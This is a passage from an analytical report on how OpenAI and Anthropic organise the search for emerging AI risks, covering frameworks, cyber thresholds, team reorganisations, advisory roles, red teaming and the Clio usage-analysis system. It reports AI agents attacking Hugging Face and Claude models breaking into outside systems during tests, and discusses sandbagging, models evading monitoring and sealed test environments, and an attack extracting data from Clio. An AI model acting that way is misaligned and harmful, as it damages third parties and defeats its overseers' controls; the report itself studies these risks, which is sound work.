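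A similar risk, harmful manipulation, returned to OpenAI's rules in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI describes this second framework as a document for specific regulatory obligations. Its four subjects match the four default risks in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, so manipulation seems to have returned because of regulation.

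### Cybersecurity, from a name to a crossed threshold

The cyber category is the best evidence for preparing early, because OpenAI named the risk almost three years before it concluded that one of its models had reached the highest level.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Named cybersecurity as a subject for the new team |
| December 2023 | Defined four levels of cyber capability |
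| April 2025 | Kept the two highest levels, "High" and "Critical", and reworded them |
| Before August 2026 | Rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" |
| 7 August 2026 | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, an unreleased model |
| 1 September 2026 | Designated Astra its first "Critical" model |

A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One is to find, without human help, flaws that a program's makers do not know about and develop working attacks on them. In 2023 the model had to be able to do this "across all software projects", but in 2025 OpenAI changed the requirement to many well-protected critical systems. The change made the level easier to reach and the rule more practical, since nobody could test a model on all software. The other way is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

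OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on experts' assessments and tests from the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. After further tests, it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Because the company had already defined what counted as dangerous, it did not have to argue about the definition while a valuable model waited for release.

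However, the team had six months' warning in the imagined case of 2023, and only days in OpenAI's public account of Astra. The company may have had forecasts that it did not publish. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its announcement of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version.

Under that version, OpenAI should also stop developing a Critical model further until it has specified suitable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. Continuing that work met the 2025 rule only if those controls count as the safeguards it called for, which outsiders cannot easily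 judge.

The category also left a gap, and a risk that had been on OpenAI's list since 2023 still surprised the company when it arose in an unfamiliar setting. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of advanced models and on major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The 2025 framework did call for safeguards against misaligned models at the High level in cybersecurity, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", and staff may not have thought of a test as deployment.

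### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report for The Next Web and then added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the site, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publication, and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

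In both accounts, the work continues and senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Three leaders with the same manager might share staff, meet every day and write a joint report, or they might have little in common except that manager. Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. The agreed facts do not establish this, because Jain's department may still have it, but OpenAI did not explain in its statement who compares the three leaders' findings or looks for a fourth subject.

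The reason for the change is also uncertain. Infobae, citing the Financial Times, links it to an effort to cut secondary projects, in which Sam Altman asked staff to prioritise work directly connected with ChatGPT and the company's core goals. If so, it would illustrate March's point that organisations tend to prefer work with nearer and surer returns. But a company can have good operational reasons to divide such work by subject, and OpenAI disputes that it closed the team.

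The team's last known head was Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026. If the Financial Times is right about the date, he led a central team for about six months. Infobae reports that he is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves without human involvement. He may be the self-improvement leader mentioned in OpenAI's statement, which names only Jain.

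Scandinaro's new subject, self-improvement, is also one of the three tracked categories of 2025. A model reaches the High level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be several months in which each generation of models takes a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI warned that new risks could then appear faster than its staff could identify them. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Scandinaro's work therefore still consists largely of anticipating risks, though within a single subject.

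Several people who might have remembered earlier warnings had left by then. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among recent departures.

### One central team or several subject leaders

Expertise is a strong reason to divide the work. A biologist is more likely than a generalist to notice that a model's laboratory advice has become dangerously good, and a security engineer working beside the people training a model can learn of a new ability before anyone writes a report about it. Dividing the work also gives each risk an obvious owner. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that separate categories would let it use specialists to develop tests and safeguards, but added that the categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped the risks partly for efficiency.

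Interactions between risks are the main reason to keep a central team. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI describes a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy. Such a model might get around the monitoring and sealed test environments that the company relies on to control every other risk. A cyber specialist could see this as a security problem without realising that the biology test results had become unreliable too.

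Evidence can also be missed when nobody combines results from different subjects. In an invented example, three leaders each test a new model on 100 questions from their own field. Its performance in ordinary use suggests it should solve 60, but it solves only 53 in each field. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score this low by chance about once in 11 tests, so each leader could reasonably ignore the result. Across all three tests, however, the model solves 159 questions instead of the expected 180, and a total that low would occur by chance only about once in 120 times. Somebody who saw all the results would have good reason to suspect sandbagging.

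OpenAI might not need a central team to find this pattern. Jain could combine the results if the leaders sent them to her, but she would not see the pattern if each leader reported only that the model had crossed no threshold. The 2023 framework made one team responsible for a joint report, and the head of safety could preserve that duty by requiring a joint report from the three leaders.

Other risks, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, belong to none of the three subjects. That example probably doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a leader judged on cyber tests has little reason to spend a month studying it anyway. A central team might at least have to find someone to take responsibility for it.

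| Question | Preparedness team under the 2023 framework | Subject leaders in August 2026, as OpenAI describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test tracked categories, forecast risks and look for unknown ones | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; self-improvement |
| Protected time | A workstream for unknown risks, but no reserved hours | None described |
| Models and data | Models before, during and after training; information on misuse with help from other teams | Not described |
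| Decision rights | None; the team made recommendations | None described |
| Reporting | Monthly report to the SAG, company leaders and the board | Head of safety |

Central teams also have weaknesses. The Preparedness team had to test new models as well as look for unknown risks, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than before. When time is short, tests with a launch date will usually take priority. Dividing the tests among specialists could even help, if it left a few people free to study the connections between subjects and look for new risks. Nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that it did this.

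The team's record does not settle the argument. OpenAI made sandbagging and undermining safeguards separate categories in 2025 but did not say who had proposed them. The attack on Hugging Face took place before the end of July, while the central team still existed by either account. So the reorganisation cannot have caused it, and having a central team was not enough to prevent it. A fairer comparison would need a record of how many unusual signals reached each kind of organisation and what happened to them, which OpenAI has not published.

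### New rules after August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would develop the framework further. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the company is preparing another version. OpenAI had apparently not published it by early December, but several of its announcements indicate what it might contain.

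OpenAI has called for greater use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of an activity. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company was working on a framework for this. A safety case could help with unlisted risks because a reviewer can ask what the argument leaves out, whereas a test for cyber skills covers only cyber skills. But the people who write a safety case may overlook the same things as the people who wrote the tests.

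OpenAI also changed who can report or investigate a problem. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a procedure, introduced in September, for researchers to report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. In November the company gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one purpose is to find failures that OpenAI "may not have anticipated". This is close to the old workstream for unknown unknowns, but with outsiders doing the searching. Most of their first assignments concern alignment and monitoring, so they may not notice a new danger in, say, the way people use ChatGPT.

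OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These cover stages that a review just before launch would miss. The SAG "may" review the decisions at each stage, which leaves some doubt about how often it will be involved. The Safety and Security Committee still provides oversight.

Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. They would judge a model's general ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The first threshold would prioritise whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

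The advantage of such thresholds over the tracked categories is that a large rise in general ability could prompt a search for new dangers even if the results in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement looked normal. Under the 2025 framework, somebody must name a danger and find a test for it before a model can cross a threshold. A rise in general ability would not show where to look, though, and a model could also become dangerous through new tools or uses while its perplexity stayed the same.

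## OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, Mission Alignment team and chief futurist

OpenAI has also employed people to study how advanced AI might change the company and the world, and to advise on how to prepare. A team called AGI Readiness did this work until October 2024. Some of its projects then went to a team called Mission Alignment, whose leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist" in February 2026. OpenAI did not describe either team or the futurist as having the power to block or delay a release. By August 2026 both teams had closed and the futurist had left. Most of their advice is private, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that advice about the future achieves little in an AI company.

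### AGI Readiness

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, thought the term implied too sharp a line between having AGI and not having it. He used "AGI readiness" to mean the ability to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for people's benefit. According to Fortune (2024), the team's job was to think about policies that would help OpenAI and society prepare.

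Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years. He ran its policy research before becoming senior adviser for AGI readiness, a role in which he advised the company's executives and board. When he left, OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team. Brundage writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the team's economists went to work for the company's new chief economist and the others joined various teams. He was also helping to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team.

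Brundage concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished being unready today from being on course to be unready when it matters, which he thought depended on the company's safety culture, on regulation, and on how hard AI safety turns out to be.

He gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications attracted so much scrutiny, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's, but he found they had become too restrictive. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because people often dismiss industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. He had also already told the executives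 and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI lacked.

Brundage also wrote that he had no time for some of the research he considered important, which suggests that advisers can lack time for research even when they have no launches to approve.

Brundage's essay makes a good argument for having such a team. He wrote that commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but that nobody should assume they are enough, particularly for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread across many people, or improbable but enormous. Emerging risks usually fit at least two of these descriptions. He saw regulation as part of the remedy and chose to work on it from outside OpenAI.

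### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees when it closed in early 2026 and that its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Accounts of what this meant in practice differ. OpenAI wrote in *Event Replay* (2026), on its events site, that Achiam supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, describes a team meant to keep the company's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Seven people could do a lot to remind their colleagues why the company exists, but keeping models aligned would require testing and training them.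 OpenAI's own wording better fits the job of promoting the mission, so the team that closed probably did not test models.

OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson said the members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company but did not say where. Data Phoenix also notes that OpenAI had closed Superalignment, a technical research group, in 2024. If the Mission Alignment team's work continued, the company may have lost little. But seven people spread across several teams report to different managers, and a manager preparing for a launch may have little use for a specialist in the company's mission.

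### The chief futurist

Achiam became chief futurist as the team closed. He had been at OpenAI for more than eight years, starting as a safety researcher. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he wrote that he intended to study how the world will change in response to AI, to identify what could go wrong in time to act on it, as well as what could go right. He named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in US national laboratories and in government. He did not name a manager, or anyone at OpenAI who would have to respond to their findings.

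One of Achiam's two main subjects was how AI might interact unexpectedly with world events and other sciences. He compared it to the World Wide Web, which led to online shopping. But the web and later technologies also let people download gun designs to print at home and gave private companies satellite images that only militaries used to have. Testing an early web browser for faults would not have revealed either of these developments.

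The other subject was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Using more of it tends to give better results, and Achiam expected this to affect scientific progress and competition between companies and between nations. Safety tests could also be affected, since evaluators who give a model ten minutes for a task may learn little about what it could do in ten hours. Achiam's research could therefore have led quite directly to a new testing rule, although he did not mention testing as one of its aims.

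Achiam and Pruet wrote a paper on international security with others at OpenAI. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised it in the newsletter that carried Achiam's announcement. According to Baker's summary, experts disagree so much about how AI will affect security that the uncertainty is itself a danger, because governments may miscalculate. Baker added that governments that wait for firm evidence may fall behind rivals that learn by using the technology. Achiam also spoke at OpenAI's online events, and the recording of his February talk had 846 views on the company's site.

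This work was mainly for governments, experts and the public, and it may have been useful to them. But it contained little advice on whether OpenAI should change its next model.

Achiam held the post for about five months. AInauten News' *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a report by Wired, says he told staff his departure was not due to any one incident. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories. According to AInauten News, OpenAI had not said whether the position would continue, and it has apparently not named a successor since. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among a series of departures from safety and alignment work, including Sandhini Agarwal's, who had led AI safety teams.

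The closest thing to a replacement is the Strategic Futures team, although OpenAI did not present it as one. In June 2026, before the news about Achiam, the policy writer and former White House official Dean Ball announced that he would lead it from 6 July. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, Ball describes a small team that reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Its subjects include catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments.

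On paper, Ball's team has two advantages over the futurist's post. It has a named senior manager, and its remit covers OpenAI's internal governance as well as public policy. Ball also expected to work closely with technical staff and the Preparedness team. But the team still seems to emphasise ideas. In its job notice *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, OpenAI compares the team to an internal think tank that focuses on research and writing.

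### Analysts who scan for early signs

In the same week that Achiam announced his post, OpenAI advertised a very different job, *AI Emerging Risks Analyst* (2026). The analyst would work in Intelligence and Investigations, the department that looks for abuse of OpenAI's products. OpenAI later readvertised the job as *Frontier AI Risks Lead*, and that listing describes horizon scanning in unusual detail.

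The successful applicant would watch developments outside the company for weak signals, then work with data scientists to check whether the same signals appeared among OpenAI's users. They would help keep a register of risks, ranked by how severe and common each one is, how many people it could reach and whether it is getting worse. They would write scenarios for the next 6 to 24 months and help run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. Before a launch, they would tell reviewers how people might abuse the product. Afterwards, they would track whether countermeasures were working and press for changes if they weren't.

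Suppose people on an online forum start asking chatbots what dose of a prescription medicine to take. A futurist might write about what happens to medicine when patients trust software more than doctors. An analyst would search for similar conversations in ChatGPT, estimate how many there were, and suggest a safeguard to the product team before the next launch. The analyst is much more likely to change a test this year, though the futurist's essay might matter more in ten years.

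The analyst's main readers would be the research, product, policy, preparedness and safety teams. OpenAI also wanted the findings to reach the public in ways that "reinforce OpenAI’s role as a leader in AI safety". This could conflict with another of the analyst's duties, which was to compare OpenAI with other companies and point out its gaps.

OpenAI seems to have narrowed the job when it renamed it. In an earlier version of the job notice, the company wanted experience with "a range of emerging risks". The later version focused on misalignment, self-improving AI, interactions between agents, loss of control and runaway agents. These dangers are serious, and a specialist may understand them better than a generalist, but AI developers already worry about them. The forum about medicine doses would fit the new description less well than the old one.

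OpenAI has advertised several neighbouring jobs as well:

| Job | What the person would do about new risks |
|---|---|
| Strategic Risk Analyst | Help maintain a "central view" of strategic risk by combining internal signals, outside intelligence and events |
| Agentic Risk Analyst | Find risks from AI agents that have no owner or on which work has stalled, and pass them on for a decision |
| Threat Modeler Lead | Take charge of how OpenAI identifies and forecasts severe risks, and check that its tests cover them |

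The second job addresses a weakness of most early-warning systems by having one person look for risks that nobody is responsible for. The third job, described in OpenAI's *Threat Modeler Lead*, is closest to the tests. It belongs to the Safety Systems team, whereas the job in OpenAI's *Strategic Risk Analyst* belongs to the same department as the emerging-risks job. Because the central view, the risk register and overall responsibility for forecasting are in three different places, each person could easily assume that somebody else was following a particular signal.

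Job notices show what a company wanted, but not whether it hired anyone or listened to them. A general list of 850 vacancies at OpenAI included neither title of the emerging-risks job, so the company may have filled it or given up on it. The list did include a "Novel Abuse Red Teamer" in the same department, a title that suggests a search for unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

The five questions give quite different answers for these advisers:

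| Question | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Chief futurist | Emerging-risks analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prepare OpenAI and society for more capable AI | Define and promote OpenAI's mission | Study how AI will change the world | Find early signs of new harms and misuse |
| Protected time | None described; Brundage lacked time for some research | None described | No reserved hours described, but studying the future was the main task | None described; duties include launch reviews |
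| Models and data | Not described | Not described | Not described | Outside signals, incident reports and usage trends |
| Decision rights | None described | None described | None described | None described; contributes to launch reviews |
| Reporting | Brundage advised executives and the board | Not described | Not described | Intelligence and Investigations |

The AGI Readiness team had the most senior audience and the analyst would have the best view of what users do, but OpenAI described no post that had both.

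### What the advice changed

Brundage's teams provide the best evidence that such groups can matter. By his account, they started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and drove the work on its first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI reports a model's risks and test results. Both changed how the company releases models.

Brundage credits these achievements to Policy Research and AGI Readiness together. Outside experts were already looking for ways to misuse DALL·E 2 in 2022, so the red teaming programme probably dates from his earlier team. That team also did more than give advice. These particular ideas may have survived because a working test is easier for colleagues to adopt than a memo about an unfamiliar danger, which leaves them to work out what to do.

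No public document appears to credit AGI Readiness (under that name), Mission Alignment, the chief futurist or the emerging-risks analyst with changing a specific decision, test or rule at OpenAI. The same is true of Strategic Futures, though it is only a few months old.

How much the lack of a public trace counts against these teams depends on how often good advice would become public. Suppose someone initially thinks a team is equally likely to be influential or useless, and that a useless team never leaves a public trace. If an influential team would leave one 80% of the time, finding none lowers the chance that the team was influential from 50% to about 17%. If it would leave one only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 44%.

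The lower figure seems more realistic for OpenAI. For example, the company did not say whose idea it was to add sandbagging to its framework in 2025. Mission Alignment existed at the time and may or may not have been involved. Brundage told the executives and the board where he saw gaps, but if they closed one the following year, outsiders could not link the change to what he had told them.

So the evidence doesn't show that advisory foresight is ineffective, but it gives little support to its defenders either, because a team whose advice everyone ignored would leave the same record. OpenAI could make its effect easier to judge by keeping a dated list of recommendations, who received each one, and what they decided. It would not have to publish the contents. Even a yearly count of recommendations accepted, rejected and unanswered would let the board see whether anyone was considering the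 advice.

### Freedom to speak

Defenders of small advisory groups can also argue that people without decision rights speak more freely because they have no product to protect. Executives may also be more willing to ask for a frank opinion from someone who cannot delay a launch. And a group with a veto would have to study every release, leaving less time for more distant risks.

Brundage's experience only partly supports this argument. He apparently could tell the executives and the board what he thought, but he published his bluntest verdict as he was leaving, and limits on publishing were among his reasons for going. An adviser may thus be able to speak freely to a board but not to the public. Outsiders learned that a senior adviser considered the company unready only when he left.

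Ball negotiated for the second freedom before he joined. He does not need OpenAI's approval for what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in his forthcoming book, and he would not have accepted the job otherwise. He made exceptions for matters such as lawsuits and confidential plans. But the arrangement covers only his own writing. OpenAI expects the team's program manager to coordinate internal review and approval of the team's publications, so a junior colleague with an unwelcome finding may have less freedom than Ball.

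Leaving the company is the other way to gain independence, but Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. He thought in 2024, however, that the public already had access to nearly all of the laboratories' capabilities. OpenAI offered to support his next project with money, credits and early access to models, without reviewing what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

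Small groups are also easy to close. Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months and Achiam's time as futurist about five, while the scenarios in the analyst's job description extend up to 24 months ahead. A team can therefore close before its forecasts can be checked, leaving nobody assigned to check them. Brundage arranged for Achiam's team to take over some of his projects, but it is not publicly known whether anyone took over Achiam's.

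## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts team and Institute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given much of its search for emerging risks to researchers who test the models and study usage data themselves. Its Frontier Red Team examines what models can do, its Societal Impacts team studies how people use them, and both publish many of their findings. Since March 2026 the two teams have been part of the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI and reports on them to the public. The company makes decisions about model releases through a separate procedure under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

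### The Frontier Red Team

Anthropic's early red teaming relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a turn to abilities that could matter for national security. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes a team that belongs to both the research and policy sides of the company. Some members build and run the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Others work in small groups on autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. They ask how a model could cause a catastrophe in their field, which abilities it would need and when those abilities might appear.

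Some of the team's experiments don't address an obvious danger. According to Anthropic's index of the team's publications, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month but did not do it particularly well, and in another project staff tried to operate a robot dog with Claude's help. These experiments are an inexpensive way to see how a model behaves in an unfamiliar role before customers use it in that role. They resemble open-ended red teaming, although Anthropic does not promise to repeat them for each new model.

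When one team does both required tests and exploration, the tests risk taking all its time. Something like this happened at Anthropic. The company writes in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that testing models every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024. Anthropic had also admitted to finishing its latest round of tests three days late, which gave it another reason to relax the rule. Still, the change log is more direct evidence than the interviews with responsible-AI staff that scheduled work can crowd out better work at an AI developer.

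### From puzzles to a delayed release

The team first based its warnings about cyberattacks on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants find and exploit flaws in insecure software. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set meant for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of it. Because Claude might have seen the published puzzles in training, the team wrote new ones and concluded that the improvement was real. On a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the puzzles within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

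A puzzle is much simpler than a real attack, in which an intruder must explore a network and move from one computer to another. The team therefore worked with Carnegie Mellon University on practice networks of about 50 computers. No model could complete an attack alone, but with software tools the researchers had built, Claude carried out one similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

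This meant it could watch for a model that did the same without the tools. The team expected future models to need such help less. In March 2025 it judged that current models did not yet pose a substantially higher risk to national security, but called their progress an early warning. Naming a specific sign is a good way to handle a weak signal, because colleagues can later check whether the sign has appeared.

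During 2025 Claude often finished in the top quarter of cybersecurity competitions designed for people, but it remained behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. In December the team reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found exploitable flaws worth a combined $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had exploited these contracts after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply have remembered the attacks.

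In spring 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic was holding back a model called Mythos, which it believed was a step change in cyber ability, according to *AI #162*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave his account in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead because of the delay. The first public model of this class, Claude Fable 5, came out "alongside strong safeguards", according to thezvi's *AI #172*.

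Anthropic changed a release decision within about two years of the signal from student puzzles, but it is less certain that the signal caused the change. Anthropic has written that its analyses of cyber threats contributed to Project Glasswing, in which it used Claude to find flaws in software. It gave this as an example of research changing how it releases technology. But none of these accounts identifies the test result that decided the matter or the person who first proposed waiting. Amodei was also defending his company's record. The newsletter accepts that the sacrifices he listed were costly, but suggests that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice.

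Apparently no rule required the delay. The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in important settings, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI had defined its "Critical" cyber level years before it rated Astra, whereas Anthropic seems to have relied on judgement.

This case is encouraging because it suggests that a company can act on a danger for which it has no threshold. But outsiders could not have known in advance what result would make Anthropic wait, and the company could decide differently next time. In biology, by contrast, when the team warned in March 2025 that Claude was approaching a threshold, the policy already prescribed safeguards for it. Anthropic was developing those safeguards by October 2024, invested more in them as the threshold came closer,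 and has since applied them to its most powerful models.

The team knew that Anthropic's models were good at hacking but did not know everywhere they might do it. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests.

### How Clio groups conversations

The Frontier Red Team tests models, but some dangers become visible only when many people use them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that lets Anthropic look for patterns in millions of conversations without deciding beforehand which harms to search for.

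Suppose several hundred people start asking Claude what dose of a prescription medicine to take. Clio would process their conversations in five steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic, the task and the language. A long account of somebody's illness might become "asks whether to halve a dose of blood pressure tablets".
2. Software turns each short description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups, placing each one in the group whose average it is closest to.
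3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, such as "Advice on changing medicine doses".
4. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by a feature such as how fast each group is growing.

An analyst might notice the group about doses because it had doubled in a month, even if nobody at the company had thought of the risk. Somebody would have had to decide to look for that risk before an ordinary detector could find it.

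The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, they had invented the conversations from tidy categories, so the result is only weak evidence of how Clio handles a danger that resembles nothing else. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to run it often.

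### Privacy measures and their gaps

People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation leaves out private details. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarises the groups is also instructed to omit private details, and another model removes any summary that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups when they checked an analysis of 5,000 conversations.

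For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, because a single dangerous user would never form a large group. Authorised staff can then trace a result to particular accounts and ban them if necessary. These investigations therefore have fewer privacy protections than general research, and Anthropic relies on strict limits on who can see the results.

The protections that remain in general research can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations and extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers run studies on usage data through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Testers in a third-party privacy audit could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues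 reply that the audit did not cover the new opportunities for attack that outside access creates. Outside researchers could well ask questions that Anthropic's staff would not think of, so the company has to weigh a better search for unfamiliar harms against a greater risk to privacy.

### What Clio found and what it can miss

One early discovery was a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless and broke none of Anthropic's rules by itself, so reading any one conversation would not have revealed the pattern. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they formed a coordinated network and removed them.

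Anthropic has also used Clio to watch for what Tamkin and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", for instance after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer. Before the US elections that year, staff selected conversations about politics and examined the groups Clio sorted them into. Clio did not need a list of harms, but staff had still chosen the subject. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic already prohibited, though this may simply mean that few new harms occurred.

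Clio also helped correct Anthropic's existing safety detectors, which had flagged harmless conversations about the combat abilities of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Analysts found these errors by looking for groups of conversations where the detectors' flags did not match a second model's rating of how worrying the conversations were.

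Rare harms are much harder to see. Annamalai and colleagues mention 50 conversations as a possible minimum size for a group. With that minimum, a pattern in a sample of one million conversations would have to occur at least once in every 20,000 to form its own group. A harm that occurred once in 100,000 would appear only ten times. Turning off the minimum would help only partly, because the algorithm could still place those ten conversations in a larger group with a title that did not mention the harm. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

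Clio can fail to reveal even a common harm if it groups conversations by the wrong feature. Someone who is losing touch with reality might talk to Claude about physics, and Clio might group the conversation with others about physics. Someone who comes to depend on Claude over several months might ask for recipes one evening and help with an email the next. Analysts could choose a feature that captures distress, but they would first have to think of looking for distress, which brings back part of the problem Clio was meant to avoid.

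Clio also cannot show what people do after a conversation ends, or reliably reveal their intentions. Some business customers' agreements exclude their data. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat Clio's results as leads for investigation and warn that it cannot prove a harm is absent. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's results.

### A post for a speculative question

In 2024 Anthropic also hired Kyle Fish to study model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Most companies would consider this question too uncertain to hire someone for. Nobody knows the answer, and a model's own statements are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. The question would not meet OpenAI's or Meta's conditions for adding a risk, because there is no reliable test for it.

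In August 2025 Anthropic nevertheless changed a product partly for this reason, letting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. The change took little effort and was easy to reverse, so it needed much less evidence than delaying a release would. OpenAI's researchers suggested a similarly modest change, reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks, but the company did not adopt it for months. An odd question may be more likely to reach a product team if raising it is someone's job, although the public record does not show how much Fish's role contributed to Anthropic's decision. If only one person has that job, the work may stop when they leave.

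### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026. It brought together the Frontier Red Team, the Societal Impacts team and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts its size at around 30 people. Anthropic also planned new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

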